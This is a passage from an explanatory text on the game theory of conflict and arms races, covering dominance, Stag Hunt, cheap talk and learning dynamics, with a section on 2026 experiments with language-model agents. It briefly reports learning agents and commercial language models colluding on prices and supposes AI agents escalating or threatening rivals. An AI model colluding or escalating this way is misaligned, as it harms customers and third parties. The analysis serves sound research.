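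Jervis offers a rough guide to the conditions that make attack more likely to be dominated, though neither he nor Schelling counts how often it is. He classifies situations by whether offence or defence has the advantage and whether an observer can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. States are safest when defence is stronger and looks different from offence. If the advantage of defence is large enough, they have almost no security problems. He thinks this combination was possible in the early twentieth century if leaders had understood their technology, and that nuclear missiles on submarines could create it again if nobody could find the submarines and nobody took limited nuclear war seriously.

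Jervis believes that in most periods of history, defending was easier than attacking, but the same forces could do either. A state can then wait longer before reacting to a threat, which corresponds to a higher threshold belief in the Stag Hunt. But some beliefs still justify an attack. Attacking is dominated only if holding back is better even for a player who is certain that an attack is coming, and ordinary defences seldom offer that much protection.

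Uncertainty makes it even harder to rely on deterrence. In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008) separate predatory incentives, which come from what an attacker can take, from preemptive ones, which come from fear. In their model, weapons always help to deter conflict when both sides have complete information. When the two sides assess their situation differently, adding weapons can make peace easier to sustain at some levels of armament and harder at others, according to the published version.

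Attack is therefore probably dominated only in a narrow set of cases, mainly all-out attacks on rivals that are certain to retaliate, unless an outside penalty makes lesser escalation unprofitable too. Even nuclear powers have not always been certain to retaliate. In the 1950s, each superpower relied on vulnerable forces that the other could have tried to destroy on the ground. Jervis thinks the decade would have been more dangerous if their leaders had understood this, because they would have felt more pressure to strike first.

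## How a few committed aggressors can make everyone arm

In Baliga and Sjöström's model (*Arms Races and Negotiations*, 2004), a very small chance of facing an aggressor can lead every player to arm, even though most of them would rather have peace. Fear can build up step by step because each side is unsure how much the other wants to arm. This did not happen in Schelling's model, where each side knew exactly how likely the other was to attack without good reason.

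Two players decide at the same moment whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of building, c, but not the other's. This cost covers money and whatever else a leader would have to give up, less any private benefit such as prestige. One player's payoffs might look like this:

| | Other holds back | Other arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −1.2 |
| **Arm** | 0.05 − c | −c |

A player who arms alone therefore gains 0.05 before costs, and a player who is unarmed against an armed rival loses 1.2. Suppose also that each player's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, regardless of the other's cost, and that both players know this.

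A player whose cost of arming is above 0.05 faces a Stag Hunt, because that cost is more than the 0.05 it could gain by arming against an unarmed player but less than the 1.2 it could lose by staying unarmed against an armed one. A player whose cost is below 0.05 does better by arming whatever the other does. These committed aggressors make up 5 per cent of players, and in about 90 per cent of pairs neither player is one.

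### How arming spreads

If the other player arms with probability p, arming earns 0.05(1 − p) − c on average and holding back earns −1.2p. A player should therefore arm if its cost of arming, c, is below 0.05(1 − p) + 1.2p.

The aggressors always arm, so p is at least 5 per cent, which puts the cut-off at 0.1075. Players with costs between 0.05 and 0.1075 would not gain by arming against a peaceful rival, but a 5 per cent chance of meeting an aggressor is enough to make them arm. The chance that a player arms is now 10.75 per cent, so players with slightly higher costs arm too.

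| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance of arming (%)** | 5 | 10.75 | 17.4 | 25.0 | 33.7 | 43.8 | 55.3 | 68.6 | 83.9 | 100 |

At the tenth step the cut-off passes 1, the highest possible cost, and everyone arms. Each player gets a payoff of −c instead of the 0 it would have got from mutual restraint. The aggressors lose too, because they never meet an unarmed rival.

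These steps are rounds of iterated elimination. A strategy in this game is a plan for what to do at each possible cost. The first round removes every plan that includes holding back at a cost below 0.05, because arming is strictly better there. With those plans removed, holding back at a cost below 0.1075 is also strictly dominated. The rounds continue until the only plan left is to arm at every cost, so, as Baliga and Sjöström point out, only the arms race survives.

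In an ordinary Stag Hunt, eliminating dominated strategies removes neither action. Here, a small doubt about the rival's motives is enough for elimination to remove restraint. The agents that reason best about dominance are therefore the ones that arm, which weakens the hope that rational agents will discard dangerous strategies more than anything in the ordinary Stag Hunt does.

Having fewer aggressors only slows the process. If the gain from arming alone is 0.001 instead of 0.05, one player in a thousand is an aggressor, and arming reaches everyone at the thirtieth step instead of the tenth. If the gain is exactly zero, there is also an equilibrium in which everyone holds back.

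### What stops the spread

Whether everyone arms depends on how the cost of arming varies between players. Baliga and Sjöström's multiplier condition requires that, for any cost c, the share of players with costs of c or less, multiplied by the loss from being unarmed against an armed rival, is at least c. In the example, half the players have costs of 0.5 or less and the loss is 1.2. Half of 1.2 is 0.6, so a player with a cost of 0.5 should arm if it expects everyone with a lower cost to do so.

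If the condition holds, an arms race is the only equilibrium, however small the gain from arming alone. If the condition fails and the gain is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which some players hold back.

A gap in the costs can make the condition fail. Suppose 5 per cent of players are aggressors and everyone else has a cost above 0.5. The aggressors again raise the cut-off to 0.1075, but no peaceful player has a cost that low, so the peaceful players can all stay unarmed. They will still arm, however, if they expect everyone else to. Arming spreads only if at each stage enough players are slightly less aggressive than the last ones to join.

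Lowering the loss from being unarmed also limits the spread of arming. If the loss falls from 1.2 to 0.9, players with arming costs near 1 stay unarmed even against a rival certain to arm. This breaks one of the model's assumptions, and the spread stops once a third of players have armed.

Arming also spreads only if both players' costs are uncertain. If everyone knows one player's cost, and it is above 0.1075, there is an equilibrium in which that player holds back and the rival arms only if the rival is an aggressor. And if each player is nearly sure that the other's cost is close to some peaceful value, the multiplier condition fails. Each player must be quite unsure how strongly the other prefers peace, even if it is almost certain that the other does.

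In Chicken, committed aggressors have the opposite effect. If a fifth of players always escalate, the risk of meeting one is above the 15 per cent threshold found earlier, so everyone else should hold back. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) analyses a bargaining game in which either pattern can occur. In that game, one side's aggression encourages the other's if conflict does little harm and moving first brings a large advantage, and discourages it otherwise.

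### When both players see the same game imperfectly

The arms-race model assumes that the players' costs are unrelated, but fear can also spread between players who face the same situation and see it slightly differently. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) studies global games, in which chance picks one game from a range and each player observes it with some error. It shows that with two players and two actions each, iterated elimination of dominated strategies leaves only the risk-dominant action as the errors shrink towards zero. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the risk-dominant action as roughly the best response to a belief that the other player is equally likely to take any action.

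In the Stag Hunt from the previous section, holding back against such an unpredictable rival earns 0 on average, while escalating earns 2. Escalation is therefore risk-dominant, even though both players prefer peace.

To see how elimination selects it, suppose we add s to a player's payoff from holding back, whatever the other player does. Escalation is dominant if s is below −1, and holding back is dominant if s is above 5. Between these values the game is a Stag Hunt, and players who know s exactly could either both escalate or both hold back.

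Now suppose each player sees s with a small error. A player who sees a value just above −1 knows that the other may well have seen one below −1 and will then escalate, so it escalates too. That makes escalating the better choice at slightly higher values as well, and the same argument repeats upwards. Restraint spreads downwards from 5 in the same way, because a player who sees a value just below 5 knows there is a good chance that the other will hold back. The two processes meet at 2, where a player who thinks the other is equally likely to escalate or hold back is indifferent between the two. The original Stag Hunt has s = 0, which is below 2, so the players escalate.

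In global games, elimination can also favour restraint. If s is 3, the players hold back, although both would escalate if each expected the other to. In the arms-race example, elimination can't start from restraint, because nobody's cost is high enough to make holding back dominant. Risk dominance doesn't decide the outcome in that example. If both costs were known, mutual restraint would be risk-dominant whenever they added up to more than 1.25, but the roughly 28 per cent of pairs with such costs arm along with the rest.

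*Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* extends the result to games with any number of players and actions, provided that a higher action by one player encourages higher actions by the others. As the errors vanish, exactly one strategy survives for each player. That strategy may depend on fine details of the errors, so an analyst who knew the payoffs perfectly might still be unable to predict the outcome.

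Chassang and Padro i Miquel also found, in their model of conflict between sides with different information, that unequal military strength can make peace easier to keep and that the prospect of outside peacekeepers may strengthen the incentive to stay peaceful. The finding about peacekeepers fits the arms-race example if they would limit an unarmed side's losses.

### How talk can restore restraint

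Players could try to reassure each other before deciding whether to arm. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk, because sending one doesn't directly change anyone's payoff or commit the sender to anything. Cheap talk seems unlikely to help here, since every player wants its rival to stay unarmed and would send whatever message achieved that.

The obvious arrangement is for players with low costs to say "Hawk" and those with high costs to say "Dove". It fails because an aggressor would rather say "Dove", since hearing "Hawk" gives the other player good reason to arm. Baliga and Sjöström prove that any arrangement that splits players at a single cost level still ends in an arms race with certainty.

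They found a less obvious arrangement that works, in which the most and least aggressive players send the same message. Solving their equations for the example gives these groups:

| Cost of arming | Share of players | Message | Holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.21 | 21% | Dove | Never |
| 0.21 to 0.36 | 15% | Hawk | If the other says Hawk |
| Above 0.36 | 64% | Dove | If the other says Dove |

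Players with a low cost of arming intend to arm anyway, but they say "Dove" to keep the other player unarmed. Players with a high cost say "Dove" sincerely, because they dislike arming enough to risk trusting the other player. Players in the middle care most about matching the other's choice, so they say "Hawk", which makes the other more likely to arm but removes any doubt about what the other will do. For example, a player with a cost of 0.3 expects a payoff of about −0.25 from saying "Hawk" and at best −0.27 from saying "Dove".

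The messages stop the spread because, after both players have said "Dove", each can rule out the middle group, which leaves a gap in the other's possible costs. The chance that the other will arm is then 21 out of 85, or about 25 per cent. Even the sincere dove with the lowest cost, 0.36, would arm only if that chance were above 27 per cent.

With these numbers, both players hold back about 43 per cent of the time, both arm about 30 per cent of the time, and one arms while the other holds back the remaining 27 per cent. If the gain from arming alone falls to 0.001, both hold back about 85 per cent of the time. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the probability of both holding back approaches 1 as the gain approaches zero.

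In any cheap-talk equilibrium where an arms race is not certain, aggressors must sometimes betray peaceful players by arming against them, because an aggressor that revealed itself would put its rival on guard. The paper's example of a false dove is Hitler, who signed a naval accord in 1935 that limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British, with no intention of respecting it. A costly signal might have been harder to fake.

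The arrangement also depends on players interpreting the messages as intended. There is always another equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages and arms. Talk can't help in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where arming is dominant for everyone. It also doesn't prevent the false alarms in Schelling's warning systems, because those come from faulty detection rather than doubts about motives.

### Whether AI agents fit the model

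AI agents could meet the model's assumptions if each had its own cost of arming, hidden from the others, and all of them knew roughly how these costs varied. Agents from rival developers that keep their training rewards secret might come close. Two copies of one agent would not meet the assumptions if each knew that the other had the same cost, because a peaceful copy could then infer that its rival was peaceful too, and arming would not begin to spread.

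There appear to be no direct tests of the arms-race model on AI agents, but several experiments from 2026 bear on parts of it. In the example, arming spreads through ten rounds of reasoning, and language models may not reason that far. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, gave 50 GPT-5 agents private values drawn from a known range and asked each whether to join a public project at a given price. Joining paid more when others joined, so the equilibrium had a cut-off, much as in the arms-race model. When the agents had no history to learn from, the number who joined typically differed from the equilibrium by about 7 if payoffs depended weakly on whether others joined, and by about 14 if they depended strongly on it.

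Seeing past rounds brought the agents closer to equilibrium when prices moved steadily in one direction. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents were extrapolating trends instead of reasoning about each other, because the benefit largely disappeared when prices jumped around. Their figures are less clear, since in one of the two jumping sequences, with weak dependence, seeing three past rounds cut the typical error from 17 agents to 3.

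Agents might still arm even if they reasoned shallowly. The GPT-5 agents tended to overestimate how many others would join when few should, and to underestimate it when many should. If an agent in the arms-race example simply guessed that its rival had a 40 per cent chance of arming, it would arm at any cost below 0.51.

In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) had groups of language models play a repeated Stag Hunt while a program secretly reversed some members' choices. In groups of five that needed three players to hunt the stag, the hunt succeeded 97 per cent of the time with one member reversed and 12 per cent with four. Most of this drop came directly from the reversals. In the groups with four members reversed, the hunt would still have succeeded 78 per cent of the time on the models' original choices.

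The other models became less cooperative, but gradually. This is only weak evidence against a spread like the one in the arms-race model, because a few defectors would not have given a rational player reason to stop cooperating. Hunting the stag yielded 4 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, while the safe choice always yielded 2. By the simple rule that Liu and colleagues used as a benchmark, hunting was worthwhile if each of the others had at least about a 39 per cent chance of joining in.

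Communication has also reduced conflict between language models, though perhaps for a different reason than in the theory. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin 2026), pairs of models repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, without knowing how many rounds there would be. Without communication, 65 per cent of games ended in an attack, compared with 42.5 per cent when the models could exchange non-binding messages. But each message became visible only in the next round, and nearly all the attacks came in the first, before any message could be read, so the messages can't have worked mainly by revealing the rival's type. Knowing that they would be able to talk seems to have made the models more patient.

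The payoffs also differed. Attacking a peaceful rival gave the attacker its best outcome, so a single round was a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which non-binding messages should achieve nothing. Repeating the game gave the agents a reason for restraint that the arms-race model lacks.

On an open network, agents may not know who the players are. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) studies an agent that has located a rival and must decide whether to strike it, cooperate with it or do neither, when other unseen agents may be nearby. In one example, the rival is certain to keep attacking. If nobody else acts, the agent can expect to survive 2.63 of 3 time steps if it strikes, and 1.91 if it neither strikes nor cooperates.

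Striking is the better choice, whatever else the agent believes, only if the chance that an unseen agent acts is at most 44.5 per cent. Above that, the best choice depends on the agent's other beliefs, because an unseen agent might punish a strike or help an agent that held back. If the agent assumes nothing about the agents it has not seen, the limit is below 50 per cent for every choice, including cooperation. Arguments for arming or restraint that consider only the known rival are therefore less reliable on an open network than in the two-player model.

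## Which strategies learning algorithms eliminate

A player who understands a game can rule out a dominated strategy before the first move, but an agent that learns by trial and error has to find out from its payoffs that the strategy is bad. Its learning algorithm determines whether it then drops the strategy.

### How a dominated strategy dies out

The simplest model of this process is replicator dynamics, which comes from evolutionary biology. Each member of a large population plays one strategy, and a strategy's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff, so strategies that earn less than the average become rarer.

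We can compare two strategies by the ratio of their shares. The population's average payoff affects both growth rates equally, so it cancels out, and the logarithm of the ratio grows at a rate equal to the difference between the two payoffs. Suppose one strategy always earns 0.5 more than another and they start with equal shares. After 20 time units, the logarithm of the ratio is 10, so the better strategy is e^10, or about 22,000, times as common. This holds whatever the opponents do, as long as the gap stays at 0.5.

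In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, escalating always earns at least 1 more than holding back, so escalation becomes 22,000 times as common within 10 time units. In the Stag Hunt and Chicken, the better action depends on how likely the opponent is to escalate, so neither action is bound to die out.

The same arithmetic applies to a single agent that uses multiplicative weights, a common learning algorithm. The agent keeps a weight for each action and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. After each round, it multiplies each weight by e^(ηr), where r is what the action earned or would have earned and η is a small number called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.005, which Nisan and Zerah used in their simulations, a payoff gap of 0.5 per round makes the better action about 22,000 times as likely as the worse one after 4,000 rounds.

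Replicator dynamics also eliminate strategies that only a mixture dominates. Viossat (2011), *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies*, proves this by replacing the ratio of two shares with a weighted version. In the earlier example, a₁ yields 4 against Left and 0 against Right, a₂ yields the reverse, and a₃ always yields 1. The weighted ratio is the geometric mean of the shares of a₁ and a₂, divided by the share of a₃. An even mixture of a₁ and a₂ averages 2, which is 1 more than a₃ yields, so the logarithm of this ratio rises by 1 per time unit. If all three strategies start with equal shares, fewer than one player in 44,000 still uses a₃ after 10 time units.

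These elimination results assume that every strategy is present at the start. Under replicator dynamics, a strategy with no users never gains any, so a dominated strategy can survive if nobody initially uses the strategy that dominates it.

### When dominated strategies survive

A strategy's growth is not always proportional to its payoff. Viossat considers a wider family of dynamics in which growth depends on some function of the payoff. If the function always rises with the payoff, the population eliminates any strategy that a single other strategy strictly dominates. To guarantee that the population also eliminates strategies that only a mixture strictly dominates, the function must be convex as well, meaning each extra unit of payoff adds at least as much growth as the one before.

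Otherwise, a dominated strategy can take over the population, as the a₃ example shows. Suppose payoffs of 0, 1 and 4 produce growth rates of 0, 1 and 1.5. If the opponent alternates between Left and Right, a₁ and a₂ each grow at an average rate of 0.75, while a₃ grows at a rate of 1 and takes over. A population that responds weakly to large payoffs behaves like a risk-averse player, so the earlier point about risk aversion also applies to learning.

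Hofbauer and Weibull found, in work that Viossat describes, that dominated strategies can also survive without an alternating opponent, when a population plays against itself. They added a fourth strategy to a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors. It earns slightly more than a tie against each of the original three, but choosing at random among those three always earns more on average than the fourth. Under replicator dynamics, the population settles on the random mixture and the fourth strategy disappears. If growth is not convex in payoffs, the population can instead cycle forever, with some of it still playing the fourth strategy.

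Learning in discrete steps can have a similar effect. The discrete version of replicator dynamics multiplies each strategy's share every period by its payoff plus a constant C, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. With the alternating opponent, two periods multiply the shares of a₁ and a₂ by C(C + 4) and the share of a₃ by (C + 1)². If C is 0.25, these factors are about 1.06 and 1.56, so a₃ takes over. If C is 10, they are 140 and 121, so a₃ dies out. With a large C, each period changes the shares only slightly, so the process is more like continuous replicator dynamics. Multiplicative weights avoids the problem at any step size, because the logarithm of its multiplier is proportional to the payoff.

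In this family of dynamics, then, strategies that a single alternative dominates are much easier to eliminate than those that only a mixture dominates.

### Agents that avoid empirically dominated actions

Nisan and Zerah's theorem applies even to agents that don't know the game, as long as each can compare what its actions earned, or would have earned, in past rounds. Nisan and Zerah call an action δ-empirically dominated if a single alternative has done strictly better in all but a fraction δ of the rounds so far. If δ is 0.01, an action is dominated after 1,000 rounds if the alternative did strictly better in at least 990 of them.

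A domination-avoiding agent learns to play empirically dominated actions only rarely. For any error rate ε, there must be some δ > 0 such that, over a long enough run, the agent plays δ-empirically dominated actions in at most a fraction ε of rounds on average. This must hold whatever the opponents do, even if they try to mislead the agent.

The requirement is weak enough to cover many standard algorithms:

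- In fictitious play, the agent chooses a best response to the frequencies of its opponents' past actions.
- Mean-based algorithms seldom choose an action whose average payoff is clearly below another's. They include multiplicative weights with a constant learning rate and EXP3, which learns only from the payoffs of actions it has tried.
- Multiplicative weights with a learning rate that falls over time is not mean-based, but Nisan and Zerah prove that it is domination-avoiding.
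- Algorithms with no internal regret are also covered. These ensure that, in the long run, an agent could not have gained by replacing one of its actions with another every time it played it.
- An agent can also run a separate copy of a domination-avoiding algorithm for each of a finite number of situations, such as each combination of last round's prices.

Mean-based agents qualify because an action that almost always does worse than an alternative also has a lower average payoff, provided that payoffs are bounded and the differences between them can't be arbitrarily small. For example, if payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and any two different payoffs differ by at least 0.1, an action that does worse than the alternative in 95.5 per cent of rounds has an average at least 0.05 lower.

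The main theorem applies to any finite game that domination-avoiding agents play repeatedly against each other. If an action can be removed by repeatedly eliminating actions that are dominated by a single other action, the share of rounds in which anyone plays it falls towards zero.

In the bakery and café example from the first section, menu Y earns the café more than menu X every day, so the café gradually stops serving X. Opening time A benefits the bakery only on days when the café serves X. If the café served X on 100 days before giving it up, those days are 10 per cent of the record after 1,000 days and 1 per cent after 10,000. Eventually A has done worse than B nearly every day, so the bakery drops it too. The café then finds that Z does better than Y nearly every day.

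In the first of these steps, a domination-avoiding agent will drop its own strictly dominated actions whoever the opponent is. The later steps require the other agents to be domination-avoiding too, because the bakery has no reason to drop A if the café keeps serving X.

The theorem also puts no limit on how long dominated actions take to become rare. An agent may play such an action thousands of times before then, and the action's share of rounds may never reach exactly zero. These trials hardly matter when agents are setting prices or acting in a simulation, but even one may do unacceptable harm if the action is an attack with real weapons.

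### Comparing averages eliminates more

Some of these algorithms eliminate more strategies than the theorem guarantees. If the opponent alternates between Left and Right, a₃ does better than a₂ in half the rounds and better than a₁ in the other half. It is therefore never empirically dominated, and an agent could keep playing it and still count as domination-avoiding. But a₃ averages 1, while at least one of a₁ and a₂ averages 2 or more, so a mean-based agent, which compares averages, will drop a₃.

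The same comparison works at every later stage of elimination. At each stage, some action in the dominating mixture must have a clearly higher average payoff than the action the mixture dominates. Two mean-based agents playing Conitzer and Oesterheld's quality game will therefore lower their quality step by step until they provide the worst possible service almost every time.

The arms race in the previous section also depends on averages. Suppose a player whose cost of arming is 0.08 faces a rival that arms 5 per cent of the time. In the 95 per cent of rounds when the rival is unarmed, holding back earns 0.03 more than arming. In the other 5 per cent, arming earns 1.12 more. Holding back is far from empirically dominated, but arming earns 0.0275 more on average. If mean-based agents with a finite range of possible costs learned separately for each cost, arming would spread among them much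 as it does among players who reason. Each new group that armed would raise the average payoff of arming for the next.

Algorithms with no internal regret connect learning to Pearce's lemma. If an agent using one keeps playing an action, that action must be close to a best response to the frequencies of the opponents' actions in the rounds when the agent played it. Those frequencies are a belief that supports the action, so no other strategy can strictly dominate it.

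### Why these agents cannot collude

Price collusion is easier to rule out than many other kinds of harm because single alternatives are enough to eliminate collusive prices. Nisan and Zerah study two sellers whose customers tend to prefer the cheaper product but do not all switch to it. In the simplest version, production costs nothing and every customer buys from one seller or the other. A seller that charges p while its rival charges r makes a profit of p/(1 + e^(p − r)), and the competitive price is 2.

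The table shows one seller's profit if prices must be multiples of 0.5 between 2 and 4.

| Own price | Rival charges 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 1.00 | 1.24 | 1.46 | 1.64 | 1.76 |
| **2.5** | 0.94 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.83 | 2.04 |
| **3** | 0.81 | 1.13 | 1.50 | 1.87 | 2.19 |
| **3.5** | 0.64 | 0.94 | 1.32 | 1.75 | 2.18 |
| **4** | 0.48 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.51 | 2.00 |

Two sellers that both charge 4 make 2 each, twice the competitive profit. But charging 3.5 earns more than charging 4 whatever the rival charges, and charging 3 likewise earns more than charging 3.5, so both high prices are strictly dominated. A price of 3 is not dominated at first, because it is the best response to a rival that charges 4. Once neither seller charges 3.5 or 4, however, charging 2.5 always earns more than charging 3, so only 2 and 2.5 remain.

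Nisan and Zerah prove that the same process works for any list of prices that are close enough together, and also when customers can decide not to buy. If neighbouring prices are at most ε apart, elimination removes every price more than 2ε from the competitive one. Two domination-avoiding sellers therefore end up charging close to the competitive price in almost every round. In simulations of the market that Calvano and colleagues used, with 15 possible prices and a million rounds, agents using multiplicative weights settled on the competitive price.

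The proof requires that sellers have an incentive to undercut at every step down from the collusive price. Nisan and Zerah do not claim that eliminating dominated strategies always prevents collusion. If the collusive price and the competitive price were each a best response to itself, elimination would remove neither.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same theorem means that agents that avoid dominated strategies will almost always escalate. For these agents, undercutting a rival seller is the same kind of move as attacking a peaceful neighbour, although customers benefit from the lower prices.

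### Why having no regret is not enough

Many learning algorithms have guarantees about regret. An agent's regret for an action is the average payoff it would have earned by always playing that action, minus the average it actually earned. Computer scientists call this external regret to distinguish it from internal regret. An agent has no regret if, in the long run, it would not have earned more by playing any single action every time.

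If every agent has no regret, their combined play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of actions in which no agent would gain on average by switching to one fixed action while the others kept to the distribution. The agents' actions can depend on each other, as they may if the agents learn from the same history.

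Such an equilibrium can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) gives an example in which two players want to match each other's choices and each choice has a slightly worse copy. The players can match on the worse copies in every round and have no regret.

*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) includes a traffic game that works in a similar way. Two drivers each choose between two roads, and each can also pay a fee of 0.25 that achieves nothing. If we convert costs into payoffs, a driver gets 2 for having a road alone and 1 for sharing it. The table shows the first driver's payoffs.

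| | Road 1 | Road 1 and fee | Road 2 | Road 2 and fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Road 1** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Road 1 and fee** | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| **Road 2** | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Road 2 and fee** | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Paying the fee is strictly dominated. If the drivers alternate between the two roads so that they never meet, but pay the fee every time, each gets 1.75. A driver who always took Road 1 without paying would meet the other half the time and average 1.5. Neither driver would have done better that way, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though both waste 0.25 on the fee in every round.

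Comparing a driver's results with those of a fixed action doesn't reveal the waste, because a driver who always took the same action would also lose the benefit of taking turns. Internal regret does reveal it, because it replaces one action with another only on the occasions when she took the first. If she had taken Road 1 without the fee each time she took it with the fee, she would have gained 0.25 every time.

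The loophole also allows collusion. Nisan and Zerah prove that sellers with no external regret can sustain arbitrarily high prices when customers have to buy. With the profit formula used above, two sellers could both charge 3 in ten rounds out of eleven and 30 in the other. Each would earn an average of about 2.73 per round, while no fixed price would average more than about 2.34 against this pattern. A fixed price near 3 would miss the large profit available in the round at 30, and one near 30 would lose almost every customer in the other ten.

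An algorithm that eliminates regret quickly can still play dominated strategies. Piliouras and colleagues prove that there are games like the traffic example in which every agent plays a strictly dominated strategy in every round, while their play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium at a rate proportional to one over the number of rounds, which researchers usually treat as optimal. Each agent uses only its own past payoffs, and the result still holds if the game's payoffs change slightly.

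However, Piliouras and colleagues chose the algorithms to produce this behaviour. Their theorem shows that a developer can't infer from a no-regret guarantee alone that an agent will avoid dominated actions. It is not evidence that ordinary algorithms behave this way, and several do not. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that in two-player games a large class of no-regret algorithms eliminates strictly dominated actions. The class includes regret matching, which chooses each action with a probability proportional to the agent's regret for it. These algorithms choose only actions that would have earned more, if played throughout, than the agent's actual play did. As the largest regret shrinks, every such action must be nearly a best response to the opponent's average play, which rules out strictly dominated actions.

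### Agents that value future payoffs

The Q-learning sellers of Calvano and colleagues colluded, so they can't have been domination-avoiding. Their memory of the previous round's prices doesn't explain the collusion by itself, because a domination-avoiding agent can also learn separately for each set of past prices. Nisan and Zerah trace the difference to what the agents maximise. A Q-learner estimates the immediate payoff of an action plus the payoffs it can expect afterwards. It can learn that cutting its price today leads to a price war tomorrow, and so keep its price high even though a cut would pay more in the current round. A domination-avoiding agent can't give up an immediate gain for the sake of later payoffs.

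Punishment in later rounds can make such restraint worthwhile. Suppose each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma is followed by another with probability d. A conditional player holds back until the other player escalates, then escalates in every later round. Two conditional players each get 3 in every round. A player that always escalates against a conditional player gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round. Its average payoff, with each round weighted by the chance that it is played, is 5(1 − d) + d, which is no better than 3 if d is at least one half.

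If d is 0.9, the average payoffs of two possible strategies for the whole repeated game are as follows.

| | Other is conditional | Other always escalates |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditional** | 3 | 0.9 |
| **Always escalate** | 1.4 | 1 |

Holding back is strictly dominated within a single round. Over the whole repeated game, however, the conditional strategy and always escalating are each best responses to themselves, so neither is strictly dominated. The choice between them is a Stag Hunt in which an agent should choose to always escalate only if it is more than 94 per cent sure that the other will.

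Sellers can use the same kind of punishment to keep prices high. In the pricing table, a seller that breaks an agreement to charge 4 earns at most 2.19 that round instead of 2. If the rival then charges 2 in every later round, the cheating seller makes at most 1 per round. Collusion is therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of another round is above about 16 per cent. Nisan and Zerah note that Fish and colleagues observed similar collusion between commercial language models.

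Foresight is therefore harmful in the pricing game and useful in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A developer could guarantee competitive prices by making agents ignore the future, but the same design would guarantee escalation wherever escalation is dominant in a single round. Foresight doesn't reliably lead to peace, either. The punishment that supports restraint is a plan to escalate, and an agent that cares about the future may have reason to threaten a rival or build a reputation for aggression.

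Nisan and Zerah regard this as the main limitation of their result, which they expect not to apply to sufficiently clever agents. It seems especially unlikely to apply to the agents that matter most to safety, because an agent that can't accept a short-term loss for a later gain would be of little use in diplomacy or military planning. If we instead treated each plan for the whole repeated game as a single action and had agents learn which plans to avoid, elimination would remove only plans that are dominated in the larger game, and both strategies in the table would remain.

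### What learning guarantees

At best, play reaches the iteratively undominated set. If all the agents are domination-avoiding and play the same finite game for long enough, the share of rounds in which anyone plays an action eliminated by a single alternative falls towards zero. If the agents are mean-based, this also holds for actions that only a mixture of alternatives can eliminate. In the Stag Hunt and Chicken, the set contains every action, so the guarantee rules out none of them.

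Play doesn't have to settle within the set. Piliouras and colleagues describe a game with six agents, each with two strategies, in which replicator dynamics can remain chaotic even while internal regret vanishes at the optimal rate.

Domination-avoiding agents can also do badly. Suppose two agents in Chicken both escalate in odd rounds and both hold back in even rounds. They crash every second round and average −3.5 each. Neither action is empirically dominated, because holding back would have been better in the odd rounds and escalating would have been better in the even rounds, so domination-avoiding agents could continue like this forever. Agents with no external regret could not, because always holding back would have averaged 2, but they could still settle into a pattern in which one always escalates and the other always holds back.

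## Which of the remaining strategies learning settles on

Eliminating dominated strategies leaves both actions in the Stag Hunt and in Chicken, but learning agents usually settle into some pattern of play. A hopeful argument says this pattern will be peaceful. A strategy that survives elimination is a best response to some belief about an agent's rivals, and an agent trained over thousands of rounds should have learned how its rivals behave. If attacking makes sense only to an agent with a paranoid belief, experience should correct the belief and the attacks should stop.

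The argument holds for some strategies. After a hundred crashes, two drivers in Chicken can't both keep expecting the other to swerve. But experience does not remove a fearful belief that is true, and it teaches an agent little about the results of actions it never tries.

### When the fearful belief is true

Mutual escalation is a Nash equilibrium of the Stag Hunt, so if both agents escalate, neither gains by changing alone. Each correctly expects the other to escalate, and more experience strengthens that expectation. Both would be better off with mutual restraint, which gives each a payoff of 4.

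Where a population ends up depends on how many of its members escalate at the start. If a share q of them escalate, escalating earns 6q − 1 more than holding back. Under replicator dynamics, in which better-paid strategies spread, the share changes at the rate q(1 − q)(6q − 1). Escalation therefore declines when q is below 1/6 and spreads when q is above it, so the threshold belief is also a tipping point. The table shows two populations, one starting on each side of that point.

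| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Escalators, starting above 1/6 (%)** | 20 | 26 | 53 | 98 | 100 |
| **Escalators, starting below 1/6 (%)** | 15 | 13 | 10 | 6 | 3 |

The starting points that lead to an outcome form its basin of attraction. Here the basin of universal escalation covers five sixths of the possible starting shares. If the payoff for holding back against an attacker were 0 instead of −4, the tipping point would move to 1/2 and the two basins would be equal in size.

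Restraint is harder to reach when two separate agents learn against each other, because each responds to the other's behaviour. Suppose each agent's probability of escalating follows the same dynamics. Agents that start at 10 and 20 per cent settle on restraint, but agents that start at 10 and 30 per cent settle on escalation. Only about 8 per cent of all pairs of starting probabilities lead to restraint.

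### Chicken with one population and with two

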